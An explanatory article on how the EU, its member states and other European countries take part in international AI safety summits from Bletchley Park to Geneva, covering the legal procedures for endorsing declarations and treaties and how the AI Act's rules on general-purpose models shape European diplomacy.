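# European participation in international AI safety summits and diplomacy

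## Who represents Europe at international AI meetings

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of summits on the risks and uses of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and the United Nations has since opened its own talks. Europe has no single representative at these meetings. The European Union (EU), whose 27 member states share common institutions and laws, takes part as a body. Member states such as France and Germany also take part in their own names. European countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland, represent only themselves.

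These speakers' power to commit anyone depends partly on their office and partly on the kind of text the meeting produces.

### Declarations and treaties

A summit normally ends with a declaration that governments endorse politically but that creates no legal duty. In New Delhi, for example, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration without making any concrete commitment, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). National delegations in Brussels had received the text a week earlier, in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The word "voluntary" appears ten times in its four pages, and the governments mostly "take note" of projects or "recognize" their importance.

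A government that ignores a summit declaration may face criticism, but nobody can take it to court. Over time, declarations establish a shared vocabulary and prepare for later work. The texts considered in Seoul included a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, and later in 2024 governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

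Parties to a treaty accept duties under international law, usually by signing first and ratifying later. The main example for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It is the first legally binding treaty on AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024 and ratified it twenty months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), whereas EU approval of the Bletchley declaration took three days.

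EU representatives at these meetings also speak for a body with its own AI law, the 2024 AI Act. The Act sets common rules for placing AI systems on the EU market and using them there. These rules apply directly in every member state. The Act also puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, with extra duties for models that pose large-scale ("systemic") risk.

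### The European bodies and their roles abroad

Three European bodies have easily confused names. The European Council brings together the heads of state or government of the 27 EU member states and sets the Union's general direction. The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", consists of one minister from each member state. It passes laws jointly with the European Parliament and makes the Union's policy. The Council of Europe, which produced the AI convention, is a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, with its seat in Strasbourg. Its members include all 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland.

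The European Commission, the Union's executive, usually speaks for the Union on AI. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) makes the Commission responsible for representing the Union externally, except in the common foreign and security policy and in other cases that the treaties name.

The Commission President, Ursula von der Leyen, attends AI summits alongside presidents and prime ministers. In Paris she joined European leaders and company heads at the Élysée Palace and had a speaking slot in the closing session, according to EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné*. She can announce Commission programmes at summits, as she did in Paris with a €200 billion AI initiative, but she cannot endorse a summit declaration for the Union on her own authority.

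Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, works mainly at ministerial level. The Commission sent her to New Delhi to "represent the European Union" (European Commission, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen in India for summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and she endorsed the declaration there on the Union's behalf. Her programme in Paris the year before included meetings with ministers and a panel on the Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models may sign to show how they meet their AI Act duties.

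At the level below the politicians, Director-General Roberto Viola leads the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. The department includes the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and represents the EU among the safety institutes. The AI Office also organises events at summits. In Paris, it coordinated two of Virkkunen's sessions, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025).

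In foreign and security policy, the President of the European Council represents the Union at leaders' level, and the High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, currently Kaja Kallas, conducts the policy on the Council's instructions. The High Representative's staff form the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which runs the Union's delegations abroad. When members of the UN Security Council held an informal meeting on AI, peace and security in April 2025, the EEAS published the Union's contribution as *EU Statement* (2025). Seven candidate countries, including Ukraine and Albania, aligned themselves with it, so one speaker presented the position of 34 states.

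The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months. The country that holds it chairs the ministers' meetings, except those on foreign affairs, and most of the working groups beneath them. It therefore influences AI summits mainly in Brussels, where national officials go through the drafts. It can also take part in signing, as in 2006 and 2008, when the Council's President signed political texts with Switzerland alongside the Commission.

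The European Parliament votes on treaties, but it does not negotiate and has no vote on declarations. In March 2026 it approved the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*.

National governments have the most freedom. They attend summits in their own right, and France hosted the Paris summit. They also vote in the Council on what the Commission may endorse. Hoffmeister (2017) called the arrangement a multi-layered system, where the Commission leads in important areas and the Council acts elsewhere through agents such as its President or the High Representative. AI is hard to place in that system because the same model can be both a product on the single market and a security problem.

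European countries outside the EU have no vote in the Council of the EU, and an EU signature does not commit them. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to three non-members. Switzerland rejected membership of the area in December 1992 and has relied on separate agreements with the EU since. Norway and the United Kingdom signed the AI convention in their own names on the same day as the EU.

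### Who approves a declaration

Article 17 determines who speaks for the Union but not who decides what it agrees to. The Commission and the Council took the second question to court in a dispute unrelated to AI.

In 2013 the Commission negotiated a text on a Swiss contribution of 45 million francs for Croatia, which had just joined the EU. The Commission and the Council agreed that the text was not legally binding. Two commissioners signed it for the Union without first asking the Council, which sued with the support of ten member states. The Commission had a reasonable defence. Ministers had asked for the talks in December 2012 and, according to the Commission, did not object to the result, so the signature only carried out a policy the Council had already made.

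The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Council v Commission* (2016). It reasoned that nobody can know the content of a negotiated text until the negotiation ends, so someone must then weigh the finished text against the Union's interests. That weighing is policy-making, which the treaties assign to the Council, even when the text is not binding. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision could replace it.

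In the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), its lawyers concluded from the judgment that the Council must give explicit approval twice, once to open talks on a non-binding text and again to sign it. They extended the rule to texts with many parties and to texts that the Commission presents as its own rather than the Union's. The Council had won the case, which concerned one bilateral deal, and its lawyers' reading goes somewhat beyond what the judges had to decide. In practice, the other institutions have worked with that reading. The Council, the Commission and the EEAS agreed on administrative arrangements for non-binding texts in December 2017, and the AI summits have followed them.

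Paris shows the full procedure:

- On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the Council that it meant to take part and to endorse the resulting statements.
- On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate.
- On 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 Commission officials took drafts to the Council's working party on telecommunications, where national delegations commented.
- On 4 February the Commission submitted the final text, revised in the light of those comments, as set out in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025).
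- On 6 February, four days before the summit opened, the vote closed with all delegations in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

Italy attached a reservation to its vote, saying it had too few details about a public-interest AI platform planned for the summit and would decide later whether to join. Voting for the Union's endorsement of the text evidently did not commit a member state to every related project.

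Hosts do not always leave time for the Council to approve negotiations and endorsement separately. For Bletchley, delegations approved both in a single written vote held from 27 to 30 October 2023, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023). The two steps were also combined for Seoul because the organisers announced late that they wanted signatures. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) put the approval on the agenda for 21 May, the day the summit opened. It also asked ministers to let the Commission accept last-minute changes that did not alter the substance of the EU's positions. The Council does have control, but under a tight timetable it can do little more than accept or reject a text that others have written.

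### What changes when the text is a treaty

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets out how the EU makes a binding international agreement. The Commission recommends opening negotiations, or the High Representative does if the agreement mainly concerns foreign and security policy. The Council authorises the talks, names the negotiator and may issue instructions. When the talks end, it authorises the signature. The Council then needs the Parliament's consent before concluding an agreement in a field where the two make law jointly, as they did for the AI Act. The Council normally decides by qualified majority (at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population), so one government alone cannot usually block an agreement.

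None of this applies to a declaration, as the Commission and the Council agreed in the Swiss case. That is why the Parliament has had no vote on any summit text.

A treaty also raises the question of external competence, the EU's legal power to act internationally, either alone or alongside its member states. The governing rule comes from a dispute over a European road transport agreement (ERTA, or AETR in French). The Court of Justice (1971) held that once the Community, the EU's forerunner, had adopted common rules in a field, member states could no longer make agreements with outside countries that affected those rules. For example, if France promised Japan by treaty to admit AI systems that the AI Act keeps off the market, it would have to break either the treaty or EU law.

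Article 3(2) TFEU now gives the Union alone the power to conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The Council of the European Union applied this rule to AI in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), by which the EU joined the AI convention. Because the convention and the AI Act largely overlap, ministers concluded that the Union had exclusive competence and that only the Union should become a party. France and Germany are therefore not parties to the convention in their own right, although both belong to the organisation that drew it up.

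Each member government may send a representative in the Union's delegation to the meetings of the parties. The Union is to seek 27 votes at those meetings, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the convention alongside the Union. Ministers also declined to make the decision a general rule, so the institutions must examine the division of powers again for any future agreement on AI.

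The ERTA rule concerns legal obligations, and a declaration contains none, so a member state can endorse a summit text on subjects that the AI Act covers. It still has to obey the AI Act at home, and a government that endorsed something that clearly contradicted EU law would probably face complaints that it had breached its duty of loyal cooperation with the Union.

National security limits the Union's role because Article 4(2) TEU makes it the sole responsibility of each member state, whether or not a text is binding. In the decision on the AI convention, ministers told the Commission not even to discuss AI activities that protect national security interests. The AI Act also excludes systems that exclusively serve national security. This leaves an awkward gap at summits on frontier AI, where national security services expect to speak for themselves on some of the gravest dangers under discussion,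 such as attacks on power grids.

### One statement for 28 parties: Geneva, July 2026

On 6 and 7 July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Roberto Viola read the European statement "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States", according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The statement sets out the EU's general approach to governing AI.

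Viola is a Commission official, not a diplomat or a minister. That fits Article 17, because the rules for AI on the single market lie outside the common foreign and security policy. The diplomatic service still published the text, as it does with much of what the Union tells the UN. The mention of the member states mattered because they are full members of the UN, while the EU is only an observer. The statement also covered children's safety, power grids and cross-border preparedness, where national governments hold much of the power, so a speaker for the Union alone could not have fully covered these subjects.

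Viola's statement was not an agreement with anyone, so it needed no ratification and no vote in the Parliament, and it left all 27 governments free to speak for themselves.

### Why the EU and its members sign the same text

The European Union and individual European countries often sign the same summit statements. The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025) that France and the European Union both signed the Paris statement, while the United Kingdom did not.

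A host that wants commitments on both EU regulation and national security needs the Commission and national governments to sign. The Commission can endorse a text for the Union and answer for the AI Act, but it cannot promise anything about French intelligence agencies or German defence research. The French and German governments can make those promises, but they cannot change the AI Act by themselves. Governments also have a political motive for this arrangement. In their decision on the AI convention, ministers called it "of the utmost importance" that the Union and its member states keep a "direct and active role" in international talks.

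Lists of signatories therefore need careful reading. The EU's signature does not add a country to the total, and a member state missing from the list has not necessarily rejected the text. All 27 delegations voted for the EU to endorse both the Bletchley and the Paris declarations, including those whose governments did not sign separately. Britain, Norway and Switzerland are not EU members and had no part in these votes, so the EU's endorsement does not indicate their support.

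## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 to 2024

### The G7 code of conduct

European governments were already working on advanced AI in the Group of Seven (G7) before the first summit. The United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy are members, and the EU takes part in the group's meetings. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the group launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The governments agreed the code on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, according to The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023).

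The non-binding code recommends that developers "red-team" their systems, which means deliberately attacking them to find out how they can go wrong. It also recommends that they watermark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, and publish reports on the abilities and limits of their most advanced systems. This account comes from Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), which attributes the code to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) but appears to be describing the G7 text.

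The code gave the EU a common position with its main partners while the EU was still negotiating its own AI Act. Participants at Bletchley Park expected the code to serve as a baseline for frontier developers, and leaders at the Seoul summit promised to keep working to put it into practice.

### Why the United Kingdom called a summit

The G7 code set out how companies should behave, but it came from a small group of rich democracies. Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, wanted a larger group of countries to agree on the dangers of AI. According to Africanews (2023), he said he would push for "the first ever international statement about the nature of these risks" and drew a comparison with climate change. In the longer term, he wanted governments to work together to make sure AI systems are safe before companies release them.

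The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the summit's official purpose was to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Four of the five objectives the government had published in September concerned frontier risks and safety work. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

Sunak was also trying to put the United Kingdom at the forefront of both developing and regulating AI, as Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported. His government had considered launching a new regulatory body but reportedly backed away when others showed little enthusiasm. By the opening day, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan was telling reporters that the summit was not meant to produce a blueprint for global legislation.

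The organisers deliberately kept the meeting small. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, said the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people came in the end.

### Who came to Bletchley Park

The official list of confirmed attendees, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes six EU member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. It also includes the European Commission and the Council of Europe as multilateral organisations. Switzerland, Ukraine and Türkiye also attended. Norway and the other 21 EU member states, including Poland and Sweden, are not on the list. Bloomberg's sources said that every invited country was sending a senior representative, so the list of attendees is probably close to the list of invitations.

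The official list names governments, not people. Other records show that two of the four most prominent leaders from the EU attended:

- **Ursula von der Leyen** attended on 2 November and met Sunak that morning, as recorded in UK Government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023). Her attendance had been in doubt in October because of the war between Israel and Hamas.
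- **Giorgia Meloni**, the Italian Prime Minister, also attended and had her own meeting with Sunak, according to Italian Government's *President Meloni attends AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- **Emmanuel Macron**, the French President, almost certainly stayed away. Bruno Le Maire, the French economy and finance minister, stood in the leaders' group photograph on 2 November.
- **Olaf Scholz**, the German Chancellor, almost certainly stayed away too. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, appeared in the photograph.

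Indirect but consistent evidence suggests that Macron and Scholz did not attend. According to LBC's *No 10 insists it is 'confident' in AI summit* (2023), there were reports by 17 October that Scholz might not come, and Downing Street replied that it was confident key players would attend. Just before the opening, The Independent expected neither man to attend. Africanews then described Meloni as the only G7 leader at the conference, evidently not counting the host.

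France and Germany were not the only countries whose leaders stayed away. US President Joe Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and Canada planned to send its industry minister. France had also agreed to host a later summit, so Macron's absence was little evidence that France lacked interest in the series.

Ministers and officials did much of the talking in the wider discussions on the first day. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, told delegates about the EU's plans for rules on generative AI, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Commission's President attended the leaders' meeting the next day. China attended the first day, but the organisers did not invite it to the more sensitive talks on the second.

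### What the Bletchley Declaration said

On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The declaration's definition of frontier AI includes the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with similarly harmful capabilities.

The governments said such models could do damage if people misused them or if developers failed to keep them in line with human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, which AI could make worse. Their central warning was that the models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They added that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands these capabilities.

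The word "catastrophic" was already in a draft that Bloomberg saw in October, so it did not come from a last-minute compromise at Bletchley Park. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The EU member states' written vote began on 27 October, so the vote probably concerned a nearly finished text.

The signatories' promises were much weaker than their warning. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies "across our countries", while accepting that national approaches might differ. This wording suited Europeans who disagreed about regulation, because the EU could continue with a binding law and the United Kingdom without one, and both could say they were following the declaration.

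A note at the end defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations that act within their legal powers. The EU could therefore join a list of countries without claiming to be one or to hold powers that belong to its member states.

The countries present also welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist, to chair the group writing it, with advice from a panel of experts from the participating countries. The team published an interim version on 17 May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit.

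Some participants wanted to go much further. Several said voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that developers might sometimes have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should begin testing models during training. The British chair recorded these ideas for later summits, but none became a commitment in the declaration.

### What governments and companies agreed on testing

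A separate text from the second day had fewer participants. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom took part individually, but Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland did not. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral AI.

The participants supported testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Under the plan, each government would ensure that outside evaluators examined the frontier models developed in its own country. It would share the results, where it could do so safely, with other countries where those models were in use. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing staff and to work towards common methods.

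This division of labour gave the largest role to the countries where the leading developers were based. Of the ten companies on the list, only Mistral had its headquarters in the EU. For models from the other nine, the EU and its member states would mostly receive test results rather than produce them. However, the text preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models from abroad. That clause mattered to the EU because the AI Act would apply to foreign companies that offered models on its market.

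British officials described the outcome more confidently than the statement justified. The chair's summary says that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the statement, they only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments "plan" to take most of the other steps. Meloni later praised the summit for defining agreed safety tests for companies, but the statement does not define any.

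The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and in May 2024 a British minister told Parliament that the institute had tested advanced models before release. Its first detailed results covered five unnamed models that were already public. The institute still needed companies' permission to examine their models, a weakness that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out at the time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

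### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts, which are easy to confuse. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, for example, treats the title of one as the full title of another.

The leaders met online on 21 May and issued two of the texts. The main one is the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Its annex on safety science is the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The EU and ten countries signed both. The European countries were France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and the others were Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United States.

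The leaders' declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, whereas the Bletchley Declaration concentrated on risk. It also calls for countries' AI rules to be interoperable, meaning that they should work together even if they differ. The leaders supported safety institutes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", a phrase broad enough to include the EU's AI Office.

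The annex is more practical, proposing that governments share information about models, build tests together and monitor harms and safety incidents. The signatories also said they aimed to form what became the international network of safety institutes.

The third text came from the ministers, who met in person in Seoul on 22 May. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the ministers of 27 countries and "the representative of the European Union". The British government presented the result as a *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. According to Brookings, the ministers' statement and the leaders' declaration contained much more about next steps on safety than on innovation or inclusivity.

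The table shows which European participants endorsed the texts from both summits. All the countries in the fourth column belong to the Council of Europe but not the EU.

| Text | EU | EU member states | Other European participants | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Yes | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Yes |
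| Statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | Yes | France, Germany, Italy | United Kingdom | No |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | Yes | France, Germany, Italy | United Kingdom | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom | No |

### Who represented Europe in Seoul

According to the Italian government's introduction to *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (Meloni, 2024), a vice-president of the Commission, whom it does not name, represented the EU in the online leaders' session. This was a lower-ranking representative than at Bletchley Park, which von der Leyen attended. Meloni sent a recording.

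The same introduction says that the leaders of France and Germany took part, which would be a higher rank than either country sent to Bletchley Park. This claim needs some caution because the Italian account also includes Australia's leader, while the Japanese foreign ministry's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* says that Australia joined only in the final documents. The Japanese account confirms that France and Germany attended but does not say who spoke for them. The session was online and lasted less than two hours, so it required far less of a leader than a trip to Bletchley Park.

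The statement does not name the EU's representative at the ministers' session either. The representative very probably came from the Commission, the only EU institution on the official list of participants (UK Government, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

The Netherlands is not on that list of attendees, but the Dutch minister is among the signatories of the ministers' statement. Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is neither on the list nor among the signatories.

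China took part in the Seoul summit but signed none of the three government texts. Its absence from the leaders' declaration is not very informative, because it is not listed among the participants in the leaders' session. Its absence from the ministers' statement is more informative, since China had a delegation at the summit and countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya signed. Brookings found the reason unclear but suggested that China may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as centred on the West.

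### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies made their own promises in Seoul. Most were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Others came from Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Mistral AI was the only signatory headquartered in the EU. London-based Google DeepMind participated as part of Google. The German developer Aleph Alpha, which had attended the Bletchley Park summit, did not sign.

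The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. According to Dods Political Intelligence, the system was meant to work as follows:

1. The company explains how it will measure the risks of its frontier models.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it.
3. It says what it will do to keep its models below those thresholds.
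4. If these measures cannot keep the risk low enough, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

A company might decide, for instance, that a model crosses its threshold if it substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. If a model did so, the company would have to add safeguards that bring the risk back below the threshold, or stop.

The commitment to stop was the most important part. Brookings judged the commitments less specific than the G7 code in most respects, since they lacked the code's detailed promises on red teaming, watermarks and transparency reports. But the code included no promise by companies to decide in advance what level of danger would be unacceptable.

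The weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but for 15 of the 16 the home government was outside the EU. The commitments therefore gave European authorities little influence over most of the thresholds. None of the promises that Dods lists would allow a government to overrule a company's decision.

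Seven of the signatories had already published safety policies, at least in some form, before Bletchley Park: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral, the only EU signatory, was not among them, so it had more left to do than its largest American competitors.

Companies were slow to deliver at first. In the autumn of 2024, several months after Seoul, Brookings still expected them to publish their frameworks and thresholds before or during the Paris summit in February 2025. Publishing a framework would meet only the easiest part of the commitment. The harder part is holding back a valuable model when the company's own rules require it, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision without access to the company's test results.

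### What European officials wanted from the summits

The fullest European proposal came from von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*. She had earlier suggested something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. At Bletchley Park she set out a broader system with four parts:

- independent scientists with public money and access to powerful computers, so that they can evaluate AI systems
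- international procedures and standards for safety testing
- a standard practice of reporting and following up every significant incident
- an international alert system, in which trusted organisations warn others about problems

She took aviation as her model for incident reporting, where investigators publish their findings so that everyone can learn from a mistake. She argued that testing before release is not enough because nobody can test complex algorithms exhaustively, so developers must also act quickly when problems appear later.

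Von der Leyen did not think companies' promises were enough. She called for binding rules and for public authorities with the power to intervene where self-regulation failed. She also wanted the future AI Office to have a "global vocation" and to cooperate with the new British and American institutes.

The Seoul texts included several of these ideas. The annex supports common scientific assessments, international standards and incident monitoring, but it does not set up an alert system. Neither of the leaders' texts makes testing or incident reporting compulsory. The EU therefore got much of the scientific cooperation it wanted from the summits but had to rely on its own legislation for enforcement.

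Italy partly shared von der Leyen's view. According to Business24, Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister for enterprise, called at Bletchley Park for binding rules on complex systems, with advance risk analysis and clear responsibility for those involved. In Seoul, Meloni spoke more about jobs and inequality. She feared that AI would replace intellectual work and hollow out the middle class. She wanted global governance mechanisms that respected different national approaches, and planned to take up AI and the labour market during Italy's G7 presidency.

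National governments also worried about overregulation. Around the time of the first summit, ministers from France, Germany and Italy met in Rome and called for an "innovation-friendly approach" to European AI rules and more investment to compete with the United States and China. Le Maire said the summit was not the right forum for examining the human rights records of the countries that signed the declaration, Computer Weekly reported.

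### Did the summits compete with other forums?

Critics doubted that Britain needed to start another international process. Anand Menon, who directs the research group UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that global approaches to AI would take shape in meetings with the United States and the EU. He thought the British market was too small for the government to make such decisions alone.

The membership of the leaders' session in Seoul also gives some support to the charge of duplication. The ten countries that signed the leaders' texts were the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Most of these governments, and the EU, had agreed the Hiroshima code only seven months earlier.

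More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter that called the Bletchley Park summit "a missed opportunity" because it had excluded workers and other people directly affected by AI. ITPro complained in *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* that governments remained far apart and had taken few steps towards regulation.

The hosts and their partners replied that the summits were meant to support the other forums. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments pledged to work "through existing international fora", and the British chair's summary welcomed the work of the G7, the OECD, the UN's advisory body on AI and the Council of Europe. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's Prime Minister, had more reason than most to defend the Hiroshima process, but he told the Seoul session that it and the summits were complementary. He argued that discussing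 safety at the summits would help companies put the G7 code into practice.

This reply is convincing for Bletchley Park. The G7 could not have produced a statement with China, India and Brazil, and the EU could not have done so through its own legislation. The argument is weaker for Seoul, where China did not sign and the leaders' group was only slightly larger than the G7. The summits did have a narrower subject than the UN or the G7, so officials could spend time on tests and risk thresholds. Brookings thought the future of the process would depend on keeping that focus on safety as governments added other goals to the agenda.

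## How the AI Act shapes European diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

In Seoul, companies promised to set their own limits for dangerous models and to judge for themselves whether a model had crossed them. The EU was already writing similar expectations into law. The Council gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the leaders' online session, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

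Much of the Act deals with AI systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications. The chapter on general-purpose models matters more for talks on frontier AI, because it covers the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. The Commission enforces this chapter itself, so its officials now attend summits as the regulator of many of the companies present.

### Which models count as a systemic risk

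The Act relies mainly on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Under Commission guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

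The safety duties begin at a level 100 times higher, 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

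Leading models have moved far beyond this threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^25 = 50

Grok 4 would therefore be at 50 times the threshold. Outside estimates like this can be badly wrong, but even if this one were ten times too high, the model would still be at five times the threshold.

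In 2024, training a model that just met the 10^25 threshold cost an estimated tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing becomes cheaper, so the Commission can change it. Compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can make a smaller model more capable than an older, larger one.

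A provider outside the EU that offers a model on the EU market must appoint a representative in the EU, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The rules therefore apply to the American and Chinese companies that dominate frontier AI.

### What providers must do and what a breach can cost

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers also have to give information to companies that build products on the model. For models with systemic risk, the Act adds four duties:

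- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- monitor, report and deal with serious incidents
- protect the model against cyberattacks

The Commission expects providers to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Several of these dangers also appear in the Bletchley Declaration. Providers that release a model under an open licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

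The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

3% × €500 million = €15 million

A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, or 3%. The ceiling is therefore proportionally harsher for small developers, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate. A company can challenge its fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

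### The dispute over binding rules in 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament called for binding duties on what it then called "foundation models". Parliament and the Council had to agree on one text, and in November 2023 their talks nearly broke down over these duties.

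France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper that Reuters reported on 18 November 2023, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits and face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, because the risk depends on what people do with a model. France also had Mistral AI to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies were trying to catch up with much richer American competitors and lobbied against strict rules.

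Supporters of binding rules replied that many products depend on a single model. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it or repair a dangerous flaw. If the law applied only to uses, it would place the duty on the company least able to fulfil it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives a similar reason, describing these models as the basis for many other systems.

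Seventeen days before the Reuters report, all three governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm but allowed for different national approaches. Endorsing that warning did not mean they would support binding rules to prevent such harm.

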